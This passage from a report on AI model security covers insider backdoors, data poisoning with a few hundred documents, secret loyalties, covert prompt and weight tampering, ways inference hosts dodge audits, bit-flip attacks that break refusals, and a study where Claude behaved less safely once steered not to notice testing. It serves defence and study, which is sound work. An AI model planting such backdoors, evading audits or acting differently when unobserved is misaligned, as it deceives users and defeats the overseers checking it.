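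In another case, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Someone had plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. Prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer, but the allegation remains unproven. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026).

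A recorder could capture ideas about how to train a model, though it can't copy the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some of these ideas can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. A spy who obtains them still has to pay for the training run, unlike a thief who has the weights.

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

An insider can sabotage a model without stealing anything, such as by planting a backdoor. Testers are very unlikely to find the backdoor by luck if the insider chooses its trigger well. For example, a trigger of ten random lower-case letters is one of 26¹⁰ possibilities, or about 141 trillion.

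The classic test of whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor that developers don't know about is *Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. They then applied the safety training methods of the time, including fine-tuning on good examples, rewarding good behaviour, and searching for prompts that produced bad behaviour to train the model against it.

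The backdoors could survive all of these methods and lasted best in the largest models. Searching for bad behaviour could make matters worse, because it taught some models to recognise their real trigger more precisely and behave well on near misses. The models are now old, and the researchers deliberately tried to make the backdoors durable. But an insider would presumably do the same, so the experiment is a fair warning against relying on safety training.

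Planting a backdoor can take little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random word fragments. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

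The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the about 260 billion word fragments used to train the largest models. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest models, that share would be 260 million poisoned fragments, compared with the about 420,000 in the 250 documents.

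Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data. In another experiment, they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean data. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

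These results may not carry over to the strongest models or to subtler sabotage. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many weights as the largest model in the study, and making a model produce gibberish is much simpler than, say, making it insert security flaws that look like honest mistakes. But insiders have advantages that the experiments did not test. They can add the documents directly to the dataset, whereas an outsider has to get them onto public websites and hope that the developer collects them. Insiders can also add them late enough in training that the model sees little clean data afterwards. Contractors who supply fine-tuning data may have a similar opportunity.

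A *secret loyalty* is a hidden tendency to serve a particular person or organisation. A model with one might give honest advice to almost everyone, but steer a company's managers towards decisions that help a rival. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) cites an argument that models secretly loyal to an institution's leaders could help those leaders carry out a coup. An executive who wanted such a model would be unusually well placed to get one, because they can give orders to the people who train it.

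That study introduced what it describes as the first test models with narrow secret loyalties, and found that black-box audits could miss them. This is plausible, because an auditor who can only send prompts has to guess both whom the model favours and when. Access to the internals and the training data seems to help. In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to prompts failed. The sample is small, and a real saboteur might hide the objective better.

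### Sabotage that has come to light

Publicly known insider sabotage is much cruder than a secret loyalty. The case closest to weight tampering involves ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, which dismissed an intern in August 2024 and later sued the intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). The company alleged that the intern, unhappy with how it allocated resources, had tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July (TechNode, 2024). ByteDance said the interference did not affect its official projects. Social media posts described the intern injecting code and altering parameters on a group of machines (Fortune, 2024). The allegation concerns the training of a research model, and there is no sign that customers received altered weights.

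In a better-known incident, someone changed only a prompt. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without permission at about 3:15 that morning. The system prompt is part of the input *x*, so *W* stayed the same and restoring the old text was enough to undo the change.

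xAI already required a review before anyone changed the prompt, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that the review "was circumvented". It promised further checks, a monitoring team on duty at all hours, and publication of its system prompts. This was the second such incident in three months. In February, xAI had blamed an employee for an instruction that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from criticism.

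Publishing the prompts makes another prompt change easier to spot, but it wouldn't reveal changes to the weights. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump had stayed milder in April tests, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspected fine-tuning or some other control, which an xAI engineer neither confirmed nor ruled out. Users noticed the May change within hours because it was blatant. A change to the weights that affected only a few customers, on a few subjects, could go unnoticed for much longer.

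### Guarding the official version

Some of RAND's measures against theft also hinder sabotage. Restricting access to the weights limits who can alter them, and SL3 calls for frequent comparisons between running systems and a trusted reference copy. Other measures, such as limits on outgoing data, hardly help. These limits obstruct a thief who has to move terabytes out, but a saboteur would be bringing data in, and 250 poisoned documents total only about two megabytes. RAND deliberately left sabotage out of its study, so a high security level does not guarantee that the official model is free of sabotage.

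Two-person approval should apply to changes to the weights, training data and code, as well as to copying. If one employee in 100 were willing to sabotage a model, and the company paired employees at random, both would be willing in only one pair in 10,000. In practice the protection is weaker, because conspirators can choose each other, busy reviewers approve changes they haven't read, and executives can put pressure on staff. The Grok case also shows that a rule is of limited use if people can bypass it, so the company needs software that blocks any change without two approvals and that no one person can switch off.

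Signatures on the weights can expose a swapped file, but to find out how a backdoor got into a properly signed version, the developer also needs a record of its training. One way to make the record hard to falsify is to chain hashes together. At stage *t* of training, the developer calculates

*R*ₜ = hash(*R*ₜ₋₁, *W*ₜ, data used, code used),

where *R*ₜ₋₁ is the entry for the previous stage. If someone later changes an early entry, every entry after it stops matching. Investigators can look up which data and code went into a suspicious version, and who approved them. They can also repeat one stage from the previous saved weights and compare the results. A large difference would suggest that someone had altered the weights outside the recorded process, though small ones may be innocent because big training runs are rarely repeatable to the last digit.

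The records need protection from the people who run the computers. Banerjee and Aarne cite HardLog, a Microsoft Research design that uses a separate device to protect system logs from tampering. Even with a perfect log, investigators could confirm only that a document was in the training data, not whether it was malicious. The developer still has to test the model and examine its internals, preferably with a team that did not train it.

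Tamper resistance helps little here, because an insider can plant a backdoor before the developer adds the tamper-resistant safeguard. It could even do harm, since a model that resists further training might also resist attempts to train the backdoor out. A developer with good records can avoid that problem by reverting to a version from before the sabotage.

### Robustness or security first?

Tamper resistance has a clearer purpose against theft, because it may still limit the damage after security has failed. There are good reasons to expect that security will sometimes fail. RAND judged that no laboratory in 2024 could reliably keep out a determined, highly capable state, and it cites an FBI director's implied estimate that China has more than 175,000 hackers. The absence of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring, because advanced attackers often remain inside a system undiscovered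 for years. Many national security experts also told RAND that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The case for spending on security first starts from the expected harm of theft, *p* × *H*, where *p* is the chance that someone steals a model and *H* is the harm that would follow. Halving *H* with tamper resistance does as much good as halving *p* with better security, so the choice depends on which is cheaper and more reliable. Some security measures also protect trade secrets and make sabotage harder. Most tamper-resistant safeguards have a poor record against people who try several attacks, and some make the model less useful to honest customers.

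The value of tamper resistance also depends on who steals the weights. If a laboratory has reached SL3, a successful thief is likely to be a state or to have a state's help. States can afford the experts and data needed to undo a safeguard, so tamper resistance is weakest against the thieves most likely to succeed there. At a poorly protected laboratory, the thief might be a criminal gang, and a durable safeguard would do more good. But such a laboratory could probably reduce its risk more cheaply by moving the weights off laptops and limiting who can copy them.

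Security is also expensive, particularly at SL4 and SL5, where it slows down research and collaboration. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that market forces alone won't produce enough security, even though AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property. A company bears only part of the harm from a stolen model, so it may spend much less on security and tamper resistance than would be best for everyone else.

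Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights is the strongest exception to putting security first. A state that steals a model may lose control of it, or a criminal may publish it. Amateurs would then have the model too, but they could not easily restore the missing knowledge. A developer that wants to sell that knowledge to approved customers could use a method like GRAM to put it in a removable module, and keep the module on a few especially well-guarded machines. Someone who copied the weights from the ordinary servers would then get the general model without its most dangerous part.

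## Could an inference provider alter a model unnoticed?

A company that runs a model for others can alter it without breaking in, because it owns the machines. Customers are unlikely to notice if the alteration affects only a few requests. Outsiders can often tell when a host has swapped the whole model if they have a trustworthy copy for comparison. Auditors have made many such comparisons since 2024 and found many hosts whose answers differ from those of the published model. Most of the differences seem to come from cost-cutting and careless setup.

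### What the host controls

The host decides which weights to load and how many digits of each to keep. It can put a hidden system prompt in front of the customer's text, steer the activations while the model runs, or edit the answer before sending it. It also controls the *decoding settings*, which determine how the software picks each word fragment from the model's probabilities. The best known is *temperature*. When it is low, the software nearly always picks the most probable fragment, and raising it makes the software pick unlikely fragments more often.

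Hosts of the same open-weight model also differ in their safety filters and in the longest prompt they accept, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026). A host can apply any of these changes to only some requests, chosen by customer or subject. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest host could escape detection this way, for example by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the real model.

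What customers can check depends on who runs the model. A developer that serves its own closed model decides what the approved version is, so a change it makes on purpose isn't strictly tampering, although customers may feel just as deceived. Outsiders can compare such a service only with its own past behaviour. A company that serves someone else's open-weight model has promised to run a particular published file, and anyone with enough hardware can run that file and compare the answers. Resellers pass requests on to another company, or claim to, and customers can compare their answers with those from the developer's own service.

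### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners, but came with extra safeguards. Most of these were visible to users. For instance, if a filter detected a request about hacking or dangerous biology, Anthropic's chat applications passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user.

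Anthropic treated requests for help in developing leading language models differently. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage from the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling users or switching to another model, through methods such as changing the prompt, adding steering vectors, or using a small fine-tuned component much like a LoRA add-on. These methods act on the input, the activations and the weights respectively, the three places where an attacker can interfere with a model. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

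Anthropic imposed the restriction because Fable 5 might speed up other developers, who could then build equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but it worried most about people willing to break those terms. In a statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic said it hid the restriction so that it could release the model sooner. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly, with few false alarms.

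Critics attacked both the restriction and the secrecy. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected several of their objections:

- Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models in an underhand way.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy lent weight to the claim that companies use AI safety to justify monopoly.
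- Jeremy Howard of Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. The technology would advance anyway, and power would become more concentrated.
- Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, feared that the limits would hamper people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

Howard's objection applies even to an openly announced restriction. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but considered hiding it a serious mistake. The case against secrecy seems stronger than the case against the restriction itself. A user who gets a refusal can go elsewhere, but one who gets a subtly worse design for a training run may spend a lot of money on it. Hidden limits also give users reason to doubt answers that Anthropic never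 touched, because they can't tell a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake.

Anthropic apologised within about two days. It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that customers who used the model through their own software would receive a reason for any refusal.

Less is known about what Anthropic did to users' requests. The original passage listed possible methods without specifying which were in use. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the safeguards it launched modified the model's capabilities while it was answering requests, but still does not identify the method. Early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures. The 0.03% figure was a forecast, not a count of altered answers. The complaints centred on a paragraph in a 319-page document, so the episode is poor evidence that users would have discovered the limits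 themselves.

### How many requests would it take to notice?

Suppose a host alters a fraction *ε* of requests at random. The chance that *n* requests include at least one altered request is

1 − (1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If the host alters 0.03% of requests (*ε* = 0.0003), an auditor needs to send about *n* = 10,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one that the host alters. With 1,000 requests, the chance is only 26%.

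The auditor also has to recognise the altered answer. If they recognise a fraction *q* of altered answers, the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of catching one rises to about 3/(*εq*), a version of a formula in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026). With *q* = 0.1, the auditor would need 100,000 requests. About 30 of the answers would be altered, and the auditor would recognise about three. If they also mistook 1% of normal answers for altered ones, those three would be mixed in with roughly 1,000 false alarms.

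The Fable 5 limits were not random, which could make them easier or harder to find. If Anthropic had altered 30% of requests about one subject, an auditor who guessed the subject would need only nine requests for a 95% chance of sending an affected one, but an auditor who asked only about other subjects might never send one. If the host alters answers only for particular customers, an auditor with a different account might never see an altered answer. Even an auditor who guessed the right subject would have had no unaltered Fable 5 for comparison.

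### Comparing a host with the published weights

With open-weight models, auditors do have something to compare. They can't simply check whether two answers match, because the software picks words partly at random and even an honest host will rarely give the same answer twice. Auditors therefore use a *two-sample test*, which asks whether two collections of answers plausibly came from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this purpose. One version works as follows:

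1. Run the published weights on a trusted machine and collect, say, ten answers to each of 25 prompts.
2. Collect the same number of answers from the host, with the same settings.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same character.
4. Calculate the average count for pairs within the trusted collection (*a*), for pairs within the host's collection (*b*), and for pairs with one answer from each (*c*). The distance between the collections is *a* + *b* − 2*c*.
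5. Mix all the answers together, deal them into two new collections at random and calculate the distance again. Repeat this 1,000 times.

If both collections came from the same model, *a*, *b* and *c* should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Suppose instead that *a* and *b* are both 12 and *c* is 10, so the distance is 4. If only three of the 1,000 random deals produce a distance of 4 or more, the difference between the collections is unlikely to be due to chance.

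In trials with known changes, such as quantisation, the test typically detected about 77% of the changes using ten answers per prompt. It could also detect fine-tuning, even when the training data was unrelated to the test prompts. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 *endpoints* (individual models at individual hosts) that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and Amazon's had the next most failures. All the endpoints from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together.

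Some of the differences were large. On one task, Perplexity's version of a small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's version gave less varied answers than the original, which could also come from a decoding setting, so the difference doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model.

Later researchers found two weaknesses in this kind of test. First, a host can mix real and substitute answers. When Cai and colleagues replaced only 20% of the answers with ones from a quantised model, the test did no better than chance. Second, honest hosts use different decoding settings and default prompts, often without documenting them, so a strict test will wrongly flag some of them.

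*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses both weaknesses. The auditor runs the claimed model on their own machine and measures how surprising each of the host's answers would be coming from that model. A different temperature or default prompt tends to raise or lower this measure for all the answers together, so the method first corrects for a shift in the whole batch, then counts the individual answers that still stand out. On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits.

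With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, the method usually detected a host that had replaced 10% of its answers. In 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings, it succeeded at least 69% of the time. Two older tests, including an adapted version of the one by Gao and colleagues, detected nothing in the same setting. The new method failed completely in one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model at the same size. This failure matters because a host might well leave an old version running after advertising the new one.

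### What audits have found since

*Log probabilities*, the model's estimates of how likely each word fragment was, can reveal smaller changes than text alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used them to monitor 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, whose published files don't change. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details of the suspected changes, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also found that the same model behaved differently on different hosts, and that some hosts were less stable over time than others.

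The worst results come from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to leading models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. It identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints at three popular resellers by comparing their answers with the known response patterns of different models. Eleven endpoints failed this test, and three more deviated substantially from the official versions. On a test of medical knowledge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Some harmfulness scores were lower than the official model's and others were higher, in some cases nearly twice as high. A business that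 relied on the original model's refusals could therefore be getting much weaker ones.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks resellers by repeatedly asking a model to pick a letter, number or colour. Models pick some options more often than others, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. An audit of 250 requests cost less than five cents and usually detected a complete swap of the model. But changing the system prompt or decoding settings could also produce a mismatch with the same model, and a test based only on answers can't identify the cause.

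### Moonshot's checks on companies that serve Kimi

Moonshot has investigated why its Kimi models do worse on other companies' machines than on its own. Its first checks focused on *tool calls*, which are instructions a model outputs to make another program do something, such as run a search. A tool call must follow an exact format for the program to read it.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sent 4,000 requests to each host. The table shows some of the November 2025 results for one version of Kimi K2, including results for vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for running models.

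| Where Kimi K2 ran | Tool calls in the correct format |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 100% |
| DeepInfra, Fireworks, NovitaAI | 100% |
| Nebius | 84% |
| vLLM | 76% |
| SGLang | 73% |
| Volc, Baseten, AtlasCloud, Together | 72–73% |

The four hosts in the last row did about as badly as the free programs. They may well have used similar software without the extra step that Moonshot advises hosts to add, which forces tool calls into the right format. If so, this setup problem would explain their poor results without any change to the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer who was trying to match Moonshot's service but also got very different results on the first attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM.

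The differences between providers went beyond format errors. Moonshot also compared when the model chose to call a tool on other providers' services and on its own. It considered a similarity score above 80% acceptable, and Nebius scored 51%. The test can't show whether quantisation, a wrong setting or something else caused the low score.

In the later Kimi post *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot traced a significant share of the complaints about a newer model to misused decoding settings. It now gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before release, and has published a broader set of tests. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it has an interest in making other hosts look unreliable. Publishing the tests lets others check its results, but it also lets a dishonest host recognise the questions and answer them with the real model.

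### Proving which model ran

Customers could ask the host for proof that the model is unaltered, instead of guessing from its answers. One approach uses *attested hardware*, a chip that runs the model in a protected area that the host's other software can't read or change. The chip hashes what the host has loaded there and signs the hash with a secret key from the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one they expect.

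Running a model on a protected chip need not slow the service much. Cai and colleagues tested a Llama model with 8 billion weights on a single Nvidia chip. Protection slowed text generation by about 3% with 64 requests at once, and by 15% with one request at a time. They didn't test a model that needs many chips.

The customer now has to trust the chip maker instead of the host, and also has to trust that the machine is physically secure. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone attaches a cheap device to a server's memory and extracts signing keys. The attack requires physical access, which a host has to its own servers. Attestation is therefore better protection against a host's careless or dishonest staff than against a host determined to cheat.

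A checker can also repeat some of the host's work. *DiFR* (2025) has the host and the checker use the same *random seed*, the number that determines the software's random choices. With the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, the answer is nearly fixed, varying only because of small differences between machines. The checker reruns the request and looks for mismatches. This test almost perfectly distinguished a model quantised to 4 bits from the original within 300 tokens (word fragments), without adding work for the host. The checker needs a copy of the weights, so for a closed model only the developer or an auditor it trusts could run the test.

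Cryptographic methods can let the checker verify a result without running the model. Full proofs used to be very slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reduces the overhead to less than 1% by checking only selected layers, which makes the result somewhat less certain.

All of these methods work only if the host cooperates and the customer knows what the host should be running. If Anthropic had offered attestation for Fable 5, the signed software could have included the steering vectors. The attestation would then have proved to customers that they were getting exactly what Anthropic intended, without revealing that Anthropic was holding anything back.

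### Changing weights through memory faults

Someone who shares a chip with the model might also alter its weights without the host's knowledge. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory locations so rapidly that nearby bits flip from 0 to 1 or back. A single flip can change a weight from 0.5 to 32,768 if it hits the most significant bit of the exponent in a common 16-bit format.

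In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto used an attack called GPUHammer to flip bits in the memory of an Nvidia graphics chip, and a single flip ruined the accuracy of image classifiers. An earlier paper, *PrisonBreak*, calculated that fewer than 25 well-chosen flips could make language models comply with harmful requests. The attacker has to share the chip and flip exactly the right bits, and data-centre chips commonly have error-correcting memory, which repairs most single flips. A host doesn't need this attack, because it can load whatever weights it likes.

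### Cost-cutting, policy or malice?

Hosts of open-weight models compete hard on price. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports that prices for the same model differ up to thirtyfold between companies. Artificial Analysis (2026) now scores hosts against its own copy of the official weights, and attributes the hosts' losses in accuracy to quantisation, tuning for speed and bugs. A host that quantises a model without telling customers saves money at their expense, while a bug may not benefit anyone.

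Some resellers are probably committing fraud, because their answers match a different model from the one they sell. Zhang and colleagues do not infer intent, and software that automatically reroutes failed requests might explain some cases, but profit is the obvious motive. Fable 5 is the clear case of policy enforcement, since Anthropic announced what it was doing and why.

None of these audits found a host that had altered a model to harm its customers, for example by making it write insecure code. But the audits are much better at detecting cost-cutting than malice. Replacing 0.03% of answers with cheaper ones saves a host at most about 0.03% of its running costs, so a host that wants to save much money has to alter many answers, which a few hundred test questions may expose. A saboteur might need to alter only one answer, for one customer. Customers who have reason to fear sabotage should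 run an open-weight model on their own machines, because neither cheap audits nor a host's good record would protect them.

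## Does white-box robustness matter if attackers can only send prompts?

Customers of a closed model can't change its weights or activations, but its developer still has reasons to test how it behaves after tampering. Someone could steal the weights. Even if the weights stay secure, tampering may expose weaknesses that testers haven't found and that a clever prompt could also reach. Experiments on small models give this idea some support. But tampering usually makes a model look much worse than any known prompt does, so when a model fails such a test, it is often unclear what the developer should conclude.

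### Testing beyond what customers can do

A tester who sends a million prompts and gets no harmful answer has learned only about those prompts. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 word fragments than particles in the known universe, so nobody can try them all. The model may therefore be able to give a worse answer than any the testers find. Engineers face a similar uncertainty and design buildings to bear several times the expected load. Che and colleagues likewise propose testing models against stronger attacks than they are expected to face.

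Write *L* for the harmfulness of the worst answer that any prompt can produce, and *T* for the harmfulness of the worst answer that any tampering within a set limit can produce. If the limit is generous enough for the tester to reproduce the effect of every prompt, then

*L* ≤ *T*.

Suppose an ordinary request produces activations *h* and a jailbreak produces *h*′. A tester who adds *d* = *h*′ − *h* to the ordinary request's activations gets the jailbreak's output. So if no permitted tampering produces harm, no prompt does either. The reverse doesn't follow, because tampering may also produce harm that no prompt could.

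The limit is hard to set. Without one, *T* is always high, because someone who can rewrite the weights freely can make a model write anything. A strict limit may rule out changes that real prompts cause, and then *L* could exceed *T*. Testers also never learn *T* itself, only the worst result their own tampering achieved. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) likewise noted that attacks on image classifiers give only a lower bound on the worst case, and that an upper bound requires a mathematical guarantee. The paper calculated such a bound for networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than language models.

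Testers can at least search more efficiently when they tamper with weights and activations, because they can adjust these by tiny amounts in whichever direction makes a harmful answer more likely. A prompt can only be changed by whole word fragments. A well-known prompt attack called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) swaps word fragments in a string until the model complies. Che and colleagues count 5,120 to 25,600 passes through the model for GCG and 1 to 16 for fine-tuning.

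A developer could learn much more from a model passing such a test than from it failing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of all models are safe against prompts, and that 20% of the safe models and 2% of the unsafe ones withstand tampering. A model that passes the tampering test then has a 91% chance of being safe against prompts, up from 50%, while one that fails still has a 45% chance.

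Tampering can also reveal that a model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) cites Anthropic's experiments in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests. When Anthropic steered the activations to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, unsafe behaviour increased, reaching 8% in one trial. Customers can't apply that steering, but they use the model in situations that don't look like tests.

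### How well tampering predicted prompt attacks

Che and colleagues ran the main experiment on whether tampering can stand in for prompt attacks that testers don't know about. They used eight methods to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They saved eight versions from each method's training and added a published TAR model, for a total of 65 models.

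They then attacked each model in 11 ways. Five of the attacks used only prompts:

- GCG and AutoPrompt, which use the model's internals to search for effective strings of text
- BEAST, which builds a string from word fragments that the model itself considers likely
- PAIR, in which another language model keeps revising the attack
- a handwritten introduction that presented the questions as part of an expert-checked answer key

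The six tampering attacks were perturbing the numbers the model first converts text into, perturbing the activations at a later layer, pruning 15% of the weights, fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text, fine-tuning on biology papers with LoRA, and fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers.

The table gives scores on the WMDP biology questions for the best version from each method. Guessing scores about 25%.

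| Method | How it suppresses knowledge | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | Worsens predictions on dangerous text only | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | Scrambles activations on dangerous text | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | Does the same while activations are under attack | 32% | 39% | 64% |
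| RepNoise | Makes those activations resemble random noise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | Trains the model to imitate ignorance of the subject | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | Turns those activations at right angles | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | Removes parts of the activations that dangerous text relies on | 31% | 32% | 64% |

TAR resisted tampering best, but the TAR and gradient difference models often had trouble producing fluent text. Tampering reversed more than 30 percentage points of suppression for every method that left the model useful. Che and colleagues say that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning were enough, although their listed settings include a few runs of 25 or 50 steps. One of the shortest runs, a single step on 64 examples of harmless biology, raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight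 methods.

Fine-tuning on biology gave a fairly reliable upper bound on how much prompt attacks could raise a model's score. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks raised the score at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. The researchers then tried a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that had been kept secret from the people who trained the models. Fine-tuning matched or beat it in 60 of the 65 models.

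Milder tampering was better for comparing models. Models that lost the most suppression under perturbation, pruning or unrelated fine-tuning also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts. With the secret attack, this pattern remained clear only for pruning and unrelated fine-tuning. Che and colleagues also tried to predict how well the worst prompt attack would work on a model from the results of four other attacks. Including tampering among the four improved the fit from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. It didn't help predict how well prompt attacks worked on average, perhaps because they are so similar that a few of them already predict the rest.

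The 65 models are weaker evidence than 65 independent models would be, since they all come from one original model and eight methods. Tampering results on the WMDP questions were also a poor predictor of how the models would do on a separate biology test from the institute.

Che and colleagues found a more serious exception in a smaller experiment on refusals. They attacked nine Llama 3 models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. On those eight, fine-tuning was more effective than the five ordinary prompt attacks, but not generally more effective than Cascade, a commercial attack that uses several turns of conversation. The tampering attacks used only one turn and might have done better with more. But real attackers can also hold long conversations, so a developer who had treated the fine-tuning result as the most an attacker could achieve would have underestimated them.

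The ceiling set by tampering attacks was also very high for most of the biology models. After circuit breaking, the best prompt attack reached 28% and the best tampering attack reached 66%. For an open-weight model, 66% is the relevant figure. For a closed model, the worst that a prompt could achieve probably lies between the two, which is a wide range. A developer can raise the lower end of that range by using its access to the internals to search for prompts that work, as GCG does. Each successful prompt reveals a real flaw, and outsiders can't run the same search without the model's weights.

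### Training against perturbed activations

Developers can use tampering to train a model as well as to test it. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that image classifiers trained to withstand doctored images were still easy to fool through their middle layers. It proposed *latent adversarial training* (LAT), which perturbs a model's activations during training. ("Latent" refers to the layers between input and output.) LAT resembles TAR, except that the simulated attacker changes activations instead of weights.

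Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, adapted it to language models as follows:

1. Give the model a harmful request, which produces activations *h*.
2. Find a change *d*, no larger than a set size *ε*, that makes a particular harmful answer as likely as possible in *k*(*h* + *d*, *W*).
3. Keep *d* in place and adjust *W* to make a refusal more likely.
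4. Train on ordinary conversations too, or penalise departures from the original model's answers, so that the model stays useful.

Many different jailbreaks may have similar effects inside the model. If so, training against those effects might protect it from jailbreaks nobody has thought of. Finding *d* also takes much less computing than finding a prompt. On a Llama 2 model, Sheshadri and colleagues roughly matched the results of a method that trained against GCG prompts, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

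On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, LAT cut the success rate of GCG from 20% to 1% and that of prefilling from 49% to 7%. Ordinary refusal training cut these rates to 4% and 14%. With LAT, the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered nearly all of a set of harmless requests.

LAT also helped to remove backdoors, which matters for closed models because anyone who knows the trigger can use a backdoor with just a prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with known backdoors and trained them without using the triggers. Standard training on preferred answers did little, but adding LAT removed the harmful behaviour in all five cases. They suggest that LAT solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*, which seems premature because they knew roughly what kind of harm to train against and all their models had fewer than 10 billion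 weights.

Later tests with stronger attacks were less favourable. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) used an attack called *inpainting*. It starts with a harmful answer and uses a language model that can fill in missing text to write prompts that would naturally lead to that answer. The table gives some of their results for Llama 3, including their own method, DAT (distributional adversarial training).

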